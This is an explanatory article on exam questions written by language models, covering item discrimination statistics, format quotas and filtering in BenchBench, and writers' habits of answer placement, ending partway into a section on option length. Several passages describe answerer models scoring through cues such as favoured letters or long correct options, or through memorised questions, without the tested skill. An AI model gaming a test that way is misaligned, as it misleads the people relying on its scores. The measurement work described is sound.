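# Format and style in exam questions written by language models, and how well such exams tell models apart

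## What makes an exam question good at telling models apart

A benchmark is an exam that researchers give to many language models, using the same questions for each. They score each model, usually by the share of questions it gets right, and rank the models by score. The ranking is meaningful only while the scores differ by more than chance would produce. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) call a benchmark saturated when its scores no longer reliably separate the best models and those scores are close to the highest level observed. Of the 60 text benchmarks they studied, 29 showed high or very high saturation. That count is fairly sensitive to how their index treats test size. The index compares the gap between the best and fifth-best scores with the error to expect from a test of that size. To keep very large tests from dominating the results, they replaced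 the number of questions with its square root, so a test of 2,500 questions counts as one of 50. When they used the full number, the benchmarks kept nearly the same order (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 18.3% stayed in the same band of the index's five.

*A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026) reports that models score above 90% on MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test covering dozens of academic subjects, and introduces Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions, in response. Writing such questions takes time and expertise, so many exam builders have language models do some of it. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 benchmarks from conferences held between 2018 and 2024 and found model-generated material in 31.2% of them. Later, Xiong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Everything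 Everywhere All at Once*, had GPT-6.1-Sol build 16 benchmarks of 200 questions each from existing datasets, and Zheng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *BenchBench*, compared models by how well they write exams. Models scored lower on Xiong's new benchmarks than on the source benchmarks, and their scores were more spread out. Human reviewers accepted between 96% and 100% of the reference answers on each benchmark, but GPT-6.1-Sol, which had written the questions, helped them check.

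An exam written by a language model reflects that model's habits. For example, *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026) reports that Llama models tend to put the right answer at A, that Qwen3 and DeepSeek models tend to put it at B, and that nearly all models underuse D. Anyone who builds or buys such an exam therefore needs to know what models tend to write, how that affects the scores and the exam's ability to separate strong models from weak ones, and whether it lets a model pass without the skill the exam is meant to measure.

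### Parts of an item, formats and marking

In test design, an item is one exam question together with its options and reference answer. The stem is the text of the question, the key is the option that counts as right, and the distractors are wrong options that should look plausible to someone who does not know the answer. *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?* (Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber, 2025) gives an example with the stem "Heat, light, and sound are all different forms of what?", the key "energy", and the distractors "fuel", "matter" and "electricity". The writer model is the language model that writes the items. An answerer is a model that takes the exam, and the panel is the fixed set of answerers on which a builder tries out the items. The same model can write one exam and be on the panel for another.

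Format means the kind of response an item calls for. The heat question above has a one-option format. Without its options, it would call for a short free answer. In a several-options version, the answerer would mark every form of energy in a list, and in a judgment version, the answerer would accept or reject the statement "sound is a form of energy". A structured answer has to fit a set layout, such as labelled fields in JSON, a text format for data. Style covers the wording and layout that can vary without changing the question itself, such as the length of the stem, the phrasing of the options and their order.

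An exam question's format largely determines how it is marked. A program marks hard-scored items by comparing letters or sets of letters with the key, checking whether two numbers are equal, or checking whether two formulas are equivalent, so that 1/2 is accepted for 0.5. A second language model grades answers to rubric-judged items against written criteria. In Bean and colleagues' review, 81.3% of benchmarks used exact matching for at least some items, and 17.1% used a language model as judge.

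Judges make mistakes, and some are hard to find. In *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro graded every answer as right or wrong. Claude Fable 5.2, a model from another company, then reviewed the answers that Gemini had rejected and flagged 3% of them as possibly correct. This suggests that few of the rejections were mistaken, but the check did not cover wrong answers that Gemini had accepted.

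Hard scoring is cheaper and repeatable, but Balepur and colleagues argue that choosing from a list tests whether a model can recognise a good answer, which is a different skill from producing one. Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference in saturation between 28 closed-format benchmarks and 31 open-format ones of similar age, so the data so far don't show that open formats stay useful for longer.

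### Difficulty and discrimination

An item's difficulty, written p, is the share of the panel that answers it correctly, so a high p means an easy item. Its discrimination is the correlation, across the panel, between answering the item correctly and the score on the rest of the exam. *Understanding Item Analyses*, a University of Washington guide for teachers, uses the same definition. If the score included the item, the item would correlate partly with itself, which would noticeably inflate the figure in a short exam.

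For items with only two outcomes, right and wrong, the correlation has a convenient form, the point-biserial formula:

r = (M1 − M0)/s × √(p(1 − p))

M1 is the mean rest-of-exam score of the answerers who got the item right, M0 is the mean for those who got it wrong, and s is the standard deviation of these scores over the whole panel (dividing by the number of answerers, not one less).

Take six models whose scores on the rest of the exam are 50, 60, 70, 80, 90 and 100. Their mean is 75 and s is about 17.08. Suppose only the top three answer the item. Then M1 is 90 and M0 is 60, the gap of 30 divided by 17.08 gives 1.76, and multiplying by √0.25, which is 0.5, gives a discrimination of about 0.88. Other patterns of success come out very differently:

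| Models that answer correctly | p | M1 | M0 | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80, 90, 100 | 0.50 | 90 | 60 | 0.88 |
| 50, 80, 100 | 0.50 | 76.7 | 73.3 | 0.10 |
| 50, 60, 70 | 0.50 | 60 | 90 | −0.88 |
| 100 only | 0.17 | 100 | 70 | 0.65 |
| 50 only | 0.17 | 50 | 80 | −0.65 |
| all six | 1.00 | 75 | none | undefined |

The items in the top three rows have the same p, but one perfectly separates the stronger half of the models from the weaker half, another barely distinguishes between them, and the other ranks them in reverse. When all six models answer correctly, M0 is undefined, so the correlation can't be computed. For real exams, the University of Washington treats correlations above 0.30 as good and those below 0.10 as poor, and notes that they seldom exceed 0.50.

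A negative value usually means that the item is flawed. Most often the key is wrong, or a second option is also defensible and strong answerers choose it. To find such items, Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, collected answers from 114 models on seven benchmarks and looked for items on which stronger models were less likely to match the key. Leaving aside items with no single best answer, 95% of the 200 most suspicious had a wrong key. This figure is probably a little high, because they used GPT-5.4's summary of several strong models' opinions to decide which keys were wrong, so disagreement between strong models and the key affected both the search and the check.

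With only six models, an item can also get a high discrimination value by chance. There are 20 ways to pick which three of the six succeed, and 4 of them give a discrimination above 0.30. So if three models got an item right at random, the item would pass as "good" one time in five. The University of Minnesota's *Item Analysis Report* suggests minimum discrimination values for classes of about 50 and 100 students. Panels of language models are often far smaller. *Lost in Benchmarks?* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used 12. A single item's value from a panel of that size is unreliable, but averaging over many items gives a more reliable result.

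A model that could predict how well an item discriminates just by reading it would save a lot of computing. *LLMs Struggle to Measure What Distinguishes Students of Different Proficiency Levels* (2026) tested whether models can do this on reading-comprehension items with known results from human students. Across 168 combinations of model and prompt, most of the overall correlations between predicted and actual discrimination were near zero or negative. Predicting how other models would fare might be easier, but for now it is more sensible to have the panel of models answer the items.

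Item response theory, a family of statistical models from educational testing, estimates each answerer's ability and each item's properties together. In its three-parameter form, an answerer of ability θ gets an item right with probability c + (1 − c)/(1 + e^(−a(θ − b))). The difficulty b is the item's position on the ability scale, and here a higher value means a harder item. The discrimination a sets how steeply the chance of success rises with ability around b. The guessing parameter c is the chance that an answerer of very low ability gets the item right, about 0.25 with four equally plausible options.

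### Why a hard item need not discriminate

Difficulty alone is a poor measure of how well an item tells models apart. An item that only the best model solves has the same low success rate as one that only the worst model solves, but Balepur and colleagues point out that the two should be treated in opposite ways. The first is what one would hope for from a difficult question, while the second suggests an error, since a weak model rarely beats all the others on merit. In the six-model table, their discriminations are 0.65 and −0.65, respectively.

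Even a faultless item separates models less well when nearly all of them, or almost none, answer it correctly. In the example panel, the gap between M1 and M0 stays at 30 whether the top three, the top two or only the top model succeeds, because the scores are evenly spaced. But √(p(1 − p)) shrinks, so the highest possible value falls from 0.88 to 0.83 and then to 0.65. If no model can solve the item, any right answers are lucky guesses, which are unrelated to ability. Guessing also raises the ideal success rate, and raises it more when there are fewer options. The University of Washington, drawing on a 1952 paper by the psychometrician Frederic Lord, gives ideal rates of 74% for four-option items and 85% for true-false items.

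Hard items can discriminate well. University of Illinois' *Test-taking with a pencil using a scantron* shows an item that only 23% of students answered correctly but that separated stronger students from weaker ones, alongside an item that everyone answered correctly and that therefore separated nobody. The guide suggests keeping some items that everyone gets right if the teacher wants to confirm that the whole class has grasped the basics. Safety tests for models may have a similar purpose. Land and Bikel dropped 8% of their items before fitting because every generative model gave the same answer, and a large share of those items were safety questions.

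*Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset* (2026) fitted an item response model to 29 models' answers to 428 questions from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE). Mathematics and the humanities and social sciences, the two largest subject groups, contributed less to separating the strongest models than their share of the questions would suggest. Engineering questions were the most informative at that level but made up only 4% of the set. The models were a small, non-random sample, so the ranking of subjects could well change with a different set of models.

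Conversely, easy questions can spread strong models out if the scoring counts consistency. Kelly and colleagues built *Humanity's First Exam* from tasks that most people solve in about a minute, and the five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try. They also estimated how often a model would get 16 tries in a row right, four on each of four closely related versions of a task. On that measure, the same five models ranged from 80.5% to 92.4%.

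An item's difficulty and discrimination depend on both the item and the group of models tested. The University of Minnesota warns that difficulty values depend heavily on the group that took the test, and for language models that group changes every few months. Today's models may all correctly answer an item that separated last year's models, giving it a p of 1.00.

### Discrimination and validity

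In Bean and colleagues' sense, an exam is valid to the degree that its scores are evidence for claims about the ability it is supposed to measure. Discrimination cannot establish validity, because it compares each item only with the other items. Suppose a writer model makes the correct answer the longest option in every item. Models that have picked up on length get almost everything right, while the others have to rely on what they know, so every item correlates strongly with the rest of the exam. The discrimination statistics look excellent, but the exam measures a preference for long options. Length here is a cue, a feature that points to the correct answer without the knowledge being tested. According to the University of Washington, judging validity generally requires a criterion from outside the exam.

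Format can also make a question separate models by a skill it wasn't meant to test, and this is harder to notice. If the answer has to be in JSON, weaker models may fail because they break the layout, and the question will then separate models by whether they can produce JSON. In Bean and colleagues' sample, 21.1% of benchmarks required structured responses. They recommend testing the formatting skill separately and allowing retries, so that a builder can subtract the effect of formatting from the result.

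A question labeled with a subject doesn't necessarily separate models by their knowledge of that subject. *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset* found that subject labels explained only 3.5% of the variance in the main patterns of response, and that a single general factor dominated. A chemistry question in that subset therefore mostly separates models by general ability.

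Wording may matter too. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) compared versions of MMLU in several languages and found that an item's discrimination in one language hardly predicted its discrimination in another, with correlations near zero or negative. The guessing parameter carried over better, with an average correlation of 0.36. The paper concludes that discrimination reflects surface features of the phrasing in each language. That may be right, but the comparison does not rule out very noisy estimates, which would also produce correlations near zero.

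An item with low discrimination is not necessarily bad. If most of an exam tests recall of facts, a sound question about applying a principle can correlate weakly with the total score because it measures something else. Deleting every item below a discrimination cut-off will tend to remove such questions, leaving an exam that has better statistics but covers less.

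## Counting the formats a model writes

The number of items a writer model produces in each format can reflect three different things. If the model was free to choose, the count reflects what it tends to write. If the model had a quota to fill, such as 60 one-option items and 20 short free answers, the count mostly reflects how well it follows instructions. If the exam builder has removed faulty items, the count also reflects which formats the model writes correctly. People call all three format preferences, but they can differ. For example, a model might never write true-false items when free to choose, write exactly 20 when the prompt asks for 20, and get the key wrong in six of them.

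In BenchBench, Zheng and colleagues had models write exams under quotas that set most of the mix of question formats. The results are informative about quotas and validity but show little about which formats models choose freely.

### How BenchBench produces its items

Zheng and colleagues started from four human-made benchmarks: CSBench for computer science, WeMath for mathematics, MedXpertQA for medicine, and ToMBench for theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe and want. They made domain cards from each benchmark. These are structured summaries that list a subject's topics and subtopics, typical terms, sample questions, and rules about language and images. The writer models get the card instead of the full benchmark. Counting English and Chinese versions of two benchmarks, and versions with and without images, there were nine variants.

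In the second stage, each writer produces about 300 items per variant, in batches. The prompt sets how many items to write in each format, how many at each of five difficulty levels, and how many should be "adversarial", meaning that they target a likely mistake. After each batch, a program compares the running totals with the quota and requests a top-up batch of whatever is missing, which moves the final mix towards the quota whatever the writer tends to produce.

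In the third stage, a program checks whether each item follows the required layout, and the panel answers the items. A separate language model then reviews a subset, reading the stem, options, key and a few of the panel's answers. It labels each item as clean, not well posed, ambiguous or wrongly keyed. Items that fail these checks, or that nobody can score reliably, count as broken, and the rest form the core.

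Six writer models and ten answerers took part in every variant, and the English computer science variant had two more of each. The six shared writers, all from 2025, were GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek's chat model, Qwen3-Next, Doubao Seed 1.6 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick. Together, the writers produced 16,669 items, of which 14,893 reached the core.

### What the validity checks remove

Zheng and colleagues published the number of items in each format before and after filtering. The last column here follows from their counts.

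| Format | Items written | Share of all items | Core items | Share of core | Lost to checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One option | 10,324 | 61.9% | 9,708 | 65.2% | 6.0% |
| Open-ended | 3,366 | 20.2% | 2,869 | 19.3% | 14.8% |
| Structured | 1,439 | 8.6% | 1,094 | 7.3% | 24.0% |
| Several options | 1,397 | 8.4% | 1,121 | 7.5% | 19.8% |
| Judgment | 141 | 0.8% | 99 | 0.7% | 29.8% |

Two further items had an invalid format label. Overall, the checks removed 10.7% of the items. They removed 6.0% of one-option items and 18.3% of all others, which raised the share of one-option multiple choice by 3.3 percentage points. The shift was small because one-option items already made up most of the exam. A builder who wants other formats has to generate more of them to make up for the losses. At these rates, it takes about 132 attempts to get 100 valid structured items, compared with about 107 for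 one-option items.

The loss figure for judgment items is the least certain. There are only 141 of them, and the 95% interval runs from about 23% to 38%, so they may be no worse than structured items. It's also unclear why they exist, since the published prompt template offers the writer four formats and judgment isn't one of them. Either some of the actual prompts differed from the template or the writers produced these items without being asked.

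A high loss rate doesn't necessarily mean that models write a format badly, because some of the lost items may have been sound but hard to grade. Open-ended and structured answers often need a language model as judge, and Zheng and colleagues told the judge to call an item broken if it was unsure. Grading difficulty can't explain the losses among several-option items, which a program marks. Those losses are more likely to occur because one debatable option is enough to spoil the answer key, whereas in a one-option item the best answer can still stand out.

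Difficulty could also explain part of the gap between formats, if the writers made their structured items harder than their one-option items. The checks removed 4.3% of items at the easiest declared level and 19.9% at the hardest, and they removed 18.5% of adversarial items compared with 8.1% of standard ones. A fair comparison of formats would hold difficulty constant.

The project's released files make that possible, and also allow a count of formats for each writer, because they record the writer, format, declared difficulty and quality flags of every item. Zheng and colleagues found that the writers ended up with different mixes of formats despite the quotas, and they chart each writer's mix. Validity differed more clearly, with the broken rate ranging from 3.5% for GPT-5 mini to 14.1% for Qwen3-Next. The rate also depended on the task. For example, Llama 4 Maverick's was 6.4% in English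 computer science and 23.9% in the Chinese version.

These rates need recounting before anyone relies on them. For English computer science, 2,390 items were written and 2,051 kept, a loss of 14.2%, yet the highest rate published for any of the eight writers is 10.4%. No weighted average of the eight rates can reach 14.2%, so the two sets of figures must use different definitions or come from different versions of the data.

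### Checking the filter by hand

Two people independently checked a sample of 150 BenchBench items, 25 from each of the six shared writers, for fatal flaws. Both gave complete answers for 146 items. At least one of them found a fatal flaw in 5 of these, or 3.4%, with a 95% interval of roughly 1.5% to 8%.

The raters agreed on 97.3% of the items, but when nearly every item is sound, two people who mostly answer "no flaw" will agree almost every time. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for this, was only 0.32, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. The published figures imply that the raters disagreed on four items, so they both flagged just one of the five items that at least one of them flagged. On a five-point scale for whether items complied with their format, alpha was −0.22, worse than chance. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to raters using the scale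 differently and giving nearly everything high marks.

The audit gives some evidence that most items are usable, but it hardly tests whether the filter removes the right ones. The filter rejected about three times the share of items that the raters did, perhaps because it discards sound items or because the raters missed flaws. The sample was also stratified by quality, so its 3.4% isn't a direct estimate for the whole exam. Across writers, the correlation between fatal-flaw rate and broken rate was 0.46, but its interval, from −0.57 to 1.00, is too wide to settle the matter. Doubao had a broken rate of 12.6%, but the raters found no fatal flaws in the 22 Doubao items that both raters assessed.

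Five flawed items are also far too few to show whether the filter is stricter with some formats than others. To find out, a builder could have people rate perhaps 50 rejected and 50 retained items in each format, without telling them which were rejected.

### How far writers depart from instructions

A writer's departure from a format quota is half the sum of the absolute differences between the requested and delivered shares of each format. For example, if the quota is 60% one-option, 20% open-ended, 10% structured and 10% several-option items, and the first batch contains 68%, 20%, 7% and 5%, the differences are 8, 0, 3 and 5 percentage points. They add up to 16, and half of that is 8, so 8% of the items would have to change format to meet the quota. Zheng and colleagues list the unhalved sum, called the L1 distance, among their measures. The calculation should use the first batch, because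 top-ups fill the gaps and hide the departure.

Knipper, Dey and colleagues (2025), in *Instructional Goal-Aligned Question Generation for Student Evaluation in Virtual Lab Settings*, looked at this question without top-ups. They had 19 small open models, none larger than about 8 billion parameters, write questions about simulated science experiments. Each request called for one question in each of five formats. Among the replies that a program could read, they recorded how often each format appeared and how often it was well formed. Multiplying the two gives the share of requests that yielded a well-formed question:

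| Format | Produced | Well formed when produced | Produced and well formed |
|---|---|---|---|
| True-false | 94.0% | 99.9% | 93.9% |
| Several options | 89.1% | 99.2% | 88.4% |
| Multiple choice, one answer | 96.7% | 86.4% | 83.5% |
| Free-response essay | 75.6% | 99.6% | 75.3% |
| Fill in the blank | 93.6% | 67.9% | 63.6% |

The models left out the essay question in about a quarter of these replies but almost always wrote it properly when they included it. They rarely left out multiple choice, but often gave it more than one right answer. Many fill-in-the-blank questions had no blank. Multiple choice ranks third in the last column, so a builder who looked only at the first column would wrongly conclude that these models handle it best.

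This seems to conflict with BenchBench, where one-option items survived most often and a fifth of several-option items were dropped, but the two projects checked different things. Knipper and colleagues' test of form checks the layout, so a several-option question can pass with the wrong letters in its key. When they had three language models rate the questions for factual correctness on a five-point scale, several-option questions averaged 4.12, the lowest of the five formats, and one-answer multiple choice averaged 4.56, which fits the pattern in BenchBench. True-false questions were second lowest at 4.24, but the raters may have marked down statements that were false on purpose. The layout percentages probably don't apply to larger models, because layout errors became less common as model size increased.

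Writers seem to depart much further from instructions about the kind of thinking a question should require. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Memorization to Creation*, used Bloom's taxonomy, a scheme from education research with six levels: remember, understand, apply, analyse, evaluate and create. They gave six models an example question and a target level for the new question. In computer science, between 36% and 58% of the usable questions matched the target, depending on the model. For every model, more than half of the misses were at least two levels too high.

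Those match rates probably understate how often the writing models hit their targets. Three GPT models assigned the levels by majority vote, and in a check on social-science questions their labels agreed with experts' only 46.6% of the time. With labels that unreliable, a model that hit every target would still seem to miss many of them. The labelling models might also share the writing models' bias toward higher levels, which would exaggerate the upward drift.

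However, human reviewers have found a similar problem. In *Automatic Generation of Inference Making Questions for Reading Comprehension Assessments* (2025), the prompt specified the kind of inference a pupil should have to make. Even with the prompt that worked best, only 46.1% of the questions matched the request. With a different prompt, 87 of 90 questions were good enough for use in schools. A general quality check won't catch questions that are well written but don't match the request.

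### What models write when free to choose

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Ask Good Questions?*, came closer to free choice. They gave four models 256 passages from Wikipedia and asked for four self-contained questions about each, without specifying a type. They then sorted the 1,024 questions from each model into ten types, along with questions from two human-written datasets. TriviaQA comes from trivia enthusiasts, while HotpotQA comes from paid online workers whose questions had to combine facts from several paragraphs. Six of the types show the main differences, in percent:

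| Question type | TriviaQA | HotpotQA | Llama 3.3 | DeepSeek-V3 | Claude 3.7 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Description or explanation | 3.0 | 1.5 | 27.1 | 44.7 | 29.4 | 37.1 |
| Outcome of an event | 0.2 | 0.8 | 11.9 | 13.8 | 9.6 | 14.1 |
| Specific fact or figure | 10.5 | 9.5 | 30.5 | 18.3 | 28.6 | 21.0 |
| Identity (who did or made something) | 34.2 | 39.7 | 12.9 | 9.3 | 14.8 | 11.2 |
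| Comparison | 0.1 | 6.7 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Verification (is this so?) | 0.1 | 6.5 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 |

The people mostly asked for names, while the models asked for explanations, outcomes and figures. Part of this difference must come from the datasets chosen. Trivia questions need short answers that a quizmaster can check, and teachers' exam questions would probably ask for explanations far more often. The near absence of verification questions still matters because they are the type closest to a judgment item. A builder who wants judgment items will probably have to ask for them.

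Comparisons between the four models are more reliable, because all four received the same passages and prompt. Zhang and colleagues repeated the test with two other wordings of the prompt. Across the three prompts, descriptive questions made up 45% to 49% of DeepSeek's output and 24% to 27% of Llama's, so the gap between these models is much larger than the effect of rewording. The gap between GPT-4o (32% to 37%) and Claude (26% to 31%) is less certain.

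Descriptive questions need longer answers. When GPT-4o answered the models' questions with the passage in front of it, its answers averaged between 24 and 35 words, depending on which model had written the questions. The human datasets' reference answers averaged about two words. Much of the difference was padding. When Zhang and colleagues looked for the shortest version of each answer that still earned the same rating, the averages fell to between 7 words for Llama's questions and 14 for DeepSeek's. Answers of that length are hard to mark by exact matching, so an exam written this way will rely on rubrics. BenchBench limited the reference answers for open-ended and structured items to fewer than 20 words.

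The models' questions were about as long as the human ones but varied less in length. Those from DeepSeek, Claude and GPT-4o averaged 15 to 18 words. Their standard deviation was around 4 words, compared with 6.5 in TriviaQA and 10 in HotpotQA. Llama's average is uncertain because the paper gives it as 23.6 words in one place and 18.5 in another for the same prompt.

Evidence on the level of thinking that model-written questions require is mixed. Bai, Ying and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Foundation Models with Language-Model-as-an-Examiner*, had GPT-4 write 10,000 questions, ten in each of 1,000 subject areas. By GPT-4's own classification, 22% tested memory, 43% comprehension and 35% analysis. In three well-known human datasets, between 78% and 95% of the questions tested memory. But Bai and colleagues' prompt asked for varied question forms and levels, which partly explains the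 spread. *ExpertGenQA* (2025) instead found a lean toward memory in MDCure, a model-written set in which about 39% of the questions required only remembering. Questions that experts had written for other experts were more evenly spread. The result depends on the prompt and on whose questions serve as the comparison, so these studies don't show that models write deeper questions than people do by default.

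None of these studies shows whether a model would choose multiple choice over another format. Zhang and colleagues asked for questions and got stems without options. Strange Loop Canon's *Introducing BenchBench*, a blog post about an unrelated project of the same name, describes a freer test. Models had to design a whole benchmark that was solvable but that leading models would fail, and they were shown their failures between rounds. GPT-5.5 wrote tasks built on procedural rules, some of which depended too much on exact schemas. Claude Opus wrote neat contest-style problems, and all the models tended to write tasks that involved sifting through messy paperwork. In the one successful benchmark, written by GPT-5.2, the answer was a single number, the reimbursable total in cents from a pile of travel expenses. These are informal impressions from a small experiment, without counts of formats,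 and the requirement that the benchmark be difficult will have influenced what the models wrote.

A builder can directly measure which formats writers choose freely, with little effort. The builder gives every writer the same list of topics, asks for exam questions without naming a format, repeats the request in at least three wordings, and counts the formats before any filtering. The prompt should contain no sample questions, because the writer may copy their format. BenchBench's prompts contain some, so they wouldn't measure free choice cleanly even without its quotas.

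## Finding habits of answer position, option length and wording

Two writer models can produce the same mix of formats and still differ in where they put the key, how long they make it and which phrases they repeat. A builder can detect most of these habits with a short program, without having any model answer the items. Position is the easiest to check, because it only requires counting how often each letter is the key.

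### Where writer models put the key

In *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?*, Tang, Duan and Cai had ten language models write four-option questions in two tasks. One task called for 200 questions in each of five school subjects, and the other for 16 questions about each of 30 BBC news articles. In a third task, five vision-language models, which take images as well as text, wrote 16 questions about each of 30 pictures.

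Models from the same family had similar habits. The three researchers found that Llama models favoured A, Qwen3 and DeepSeek favoured B, and Gemini models favoured both B and C, while models generally underused D. Llama's preference appeared in the questions about school subjects and pictures. More capable models didn't spread their correct answers more evenly. On school subjects, Mistral 7B, a small and fairly old model, had the most even spread, and Gemini 3 Pro had one of the least even. The sample included no OpenAI or Anthropic models, and newer versions of the tested models may favour other letters, so exam builders should count how often each letter is correct in questions from the model they use.

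The lettering explains only part of the habit. Tang and colleagues also asked the models to list four options without letters and give the right answer in words. In nine of the ten models, the key then came first more often:

| Writer model | Key first, with letters | Key first, without letters |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 47.9% | 56.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 47.1% | 57.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 33.1% | 41.2% |
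| Qwen3 4B | 31.7% | 40.8% |
| Qwen3 30B Thinking | 29.3% | 42.2% |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| Qwen3 30B Instruct | 19.9% | 42.3% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 17.0% | 22.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 13.4% | 23.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 11.2% | 10.8% |

The average rose from 28% to 39%. Perhaps a model writes the key first and then adds alternatives when the options have no letters, but the experiment didn't test that. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the exception, put the key third in 48.5% of its unlettered questions.

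Tang and colleagues also added a sentence to the prompt telling the models to balance the letters of the correct answers. This helped the reasoning models most. Outside the school-subject task, DeepSeek Reasoner and Gemini 3 Pro came close to using each letter equally often, while the smaller models' keys were still uneven. A balanced key can still be predictable. A model could cycle through A, B, C and D, and an answerer that noticed the cycle would get every question right. It is safer to have a program shuffle the options.

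### What an uneven key does to scores

In an invented four-option exam, the writer puts the correct answer at A in 15% of items, B in 40%, C in 35% and D in 10%. A test-taker that always picks B scores 40% without reading anything, while random guessing would average 25%. If a program shuffles the options in every item, the correct answer is B about a quarter of the time, so always picking B scores about 25%.

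An answerer can profit from the pattern without having noticed it. If q is the share of its guesses that go to a given letter and k is the share of keys at that letter, the share of guesses that succeed is

q(A)k(A) + q(B)k(B) + q(C)k(C) + q(D)k(D)

Suppose three models each know the answers to 60% of the items and guess on the rest, where the keys have the same uneven spread. The first spreads its guesses evenly, gets a quarter of them right and scores 70%. The second always guesses B and scores 76%. The third always guesses D and scores 64%. Their scores differ by up to 12 points, although they know the same number of answers. After shuffling, every k is 0.25, so the sum is 0.25 for any pattern of guessing and all three score 70%.

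How much models actually gain this way is less clear. *ABCD* (2026) reports that many models scored highest on MMLU-Pro, a ten-option successor to MMLU, when the options were in their original order. The models may favour positions that are more often correct, but a model that had memorised the published questions would show the same pattern. Piercy, Chan and Dyanatkar (2026), in *What Does Multiple Choice Actually Measure?*, found a much smaller effect on six benchmarks of questions about videos. Shuffling the options changed Gemini 3.6 Flash's score by at most 1.3 points. When they withheld the question and options and asked only for a letter, it scored close to chance. Gemini could still have a favourite letter, because favouring one wouldn't raise its score much if the correct answers were spread almost evenly across the letters.

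### Checking the key with a chi-square test

A chi-square test compares the number of keys at each letter with the number that an even spread would give:

χ² = sum over letters of (observed − expected)² / expected

The invented exam has 200 items, with 30, 80, 70 and 20 keys at the four letters. An even spread would put 50 at each. Squaring each difference from 50 and dividing by 50 gives 8, 18, 8 and 18, which add up to a chi-square of 52. If a writer placed keys at random, chi-square would exceed 7.81 only one time in twenty, so this spread is clearly uneven. With only 20 items in the same proportions, chi-square would be 5.2, which could easily be luck.

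Chi-square grows with the number of items, so dividing it by that number allows exams of different sizes to be compared. With four options, the result ranges from 0, when the correct answers are spread evenly across the letters, to 3, when they all fall on one letter. The invented exam scores 0.26. For the school-subject questions, Tang and colleagues' figures give about 0.07 for Mistral 7B and 0.50 for Gemini 3 Pro.

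The chi-square test also guards against reading too much into a small sample. Abouzeid, Wassef and colleagues (2025), in *Chatbots’ Role in Generating Single Best Answer Questions*, had four chatbots write five-option medical questions in late 2023. They concluded that Gemini favored B, which was the correct answer in 12 of its 30 questions. Its counts from A to E were 5, 12, 6, 5 and 2, which give a chi-square of 9.0. The threshold for five letters is 9.49, so this pattern could be due to chance. ChatGPT-4's counts of 11, 10, 4, 4 and 1 give 12.3, which is harder to attribute to chance. But even that result is weakened because the test assumes independent items, and three researchers had given each chatbot the same ten prompts.

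Across all four chatbots, E was the correct answer in only 5 of 117 questions, which suggests that writers rarely put the correct answer last in five-option items too. When the researchers put the options in alphabetical order, E was correct in 24 questions, close to the 23 or so expected from an even spread.

Running the test within each subject as well as on the whole exam can reveal preferences that cancel out in the total. Most of Tang and colleagues' models tended to put the correct answer at A in mathematics, even if they favoured other letters elsewhere. The strength of the habit also varies by subject. For Llama 3.2 3B, chi-square was 8.5 in biology and 329 in history, with about 200 questions in each.

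### Does the model choose the position in advance?

A language model writes a question one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and it finishes the stem before it starts the options. Tang and colleagues tested whether the model's internal state at the end of the stem already contains information about where the key will go. They recorded the hidden states, the lists of numbers that each layer of the network computes for each token. They then trained a probe, a small separate classifier, to predict the key's letter from those numbers.

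For every model probed, the predictions were better than both random guessing and always naming the most common letter. They were generally best when the probe used the last tokens of the stem, and the signal was present in many layers.

A successful probe is weak evidence of planning, because it can use anything in the stem that correlates with the key's letter. If most mathematics keys are at A, a probe that only detects mathematics will beat both baselines. The model may also encode the information without using it.

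Steering, which means changing the hidden states while the model writes, tests whether the information has an effect. Tang and colleagues took 200 questions for which Llama 3.2 3B had given A as the answer. They averaged the hidden states of stems whose key had ended up at B, subtracted the average for stems with the key at A, and added a multiple of the difference to the hidden state at the stem's next-to-last token. At the most effective setting, 22.2% of answers moved from A to B. Random changes of the same size moved 8% to 10%, so roughly half of the effect came from the direction of the change, and the rest could be simple disruption.

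Steering the answer to a new position sometimes damaged the question. In a question about the study of organisms and their environment, "ecology" moved from first place to second and the stem stayed the same, as expected if steering changed only a planned position. But a question about the largest desert became one about the largest continent. In another, the stem and options stayed the same while the declared answer switched from "heat of fusion" to "latent heat", which Tang and colleagues count as an error. The steering vector therefore encodes more than the answer's position. Tang and colleagues call their results evidence of planning-like mechanisms but don't claim an explicit plan, which seems right for an intervention on one small model.

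One of their examples suggests that answer keys can also be uneven because a model names one letter out of habit, even when that answer is wrong. Before any steering, Llama asked for the angle whose cosine is 0.5, offered 30°, 45°, 60° and 90°, and named A as the answer, although the right answer is 60°, at C. Shuffling the options can't correct such errors, so if one letter is far too common, a builder should recheck the answers at that letter before shuffling.

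### How often the key is the longest option

Shuffling the options does not change their length. Teachers often notice that models write the correct option with more care than the distractors. *Hidden pitfalls in AI-generated MCQs* (Nguyen, 2026), a letter about AI-written medical questions, describes distractors that are too brief and correct options that include an explanation, but gives no counts.

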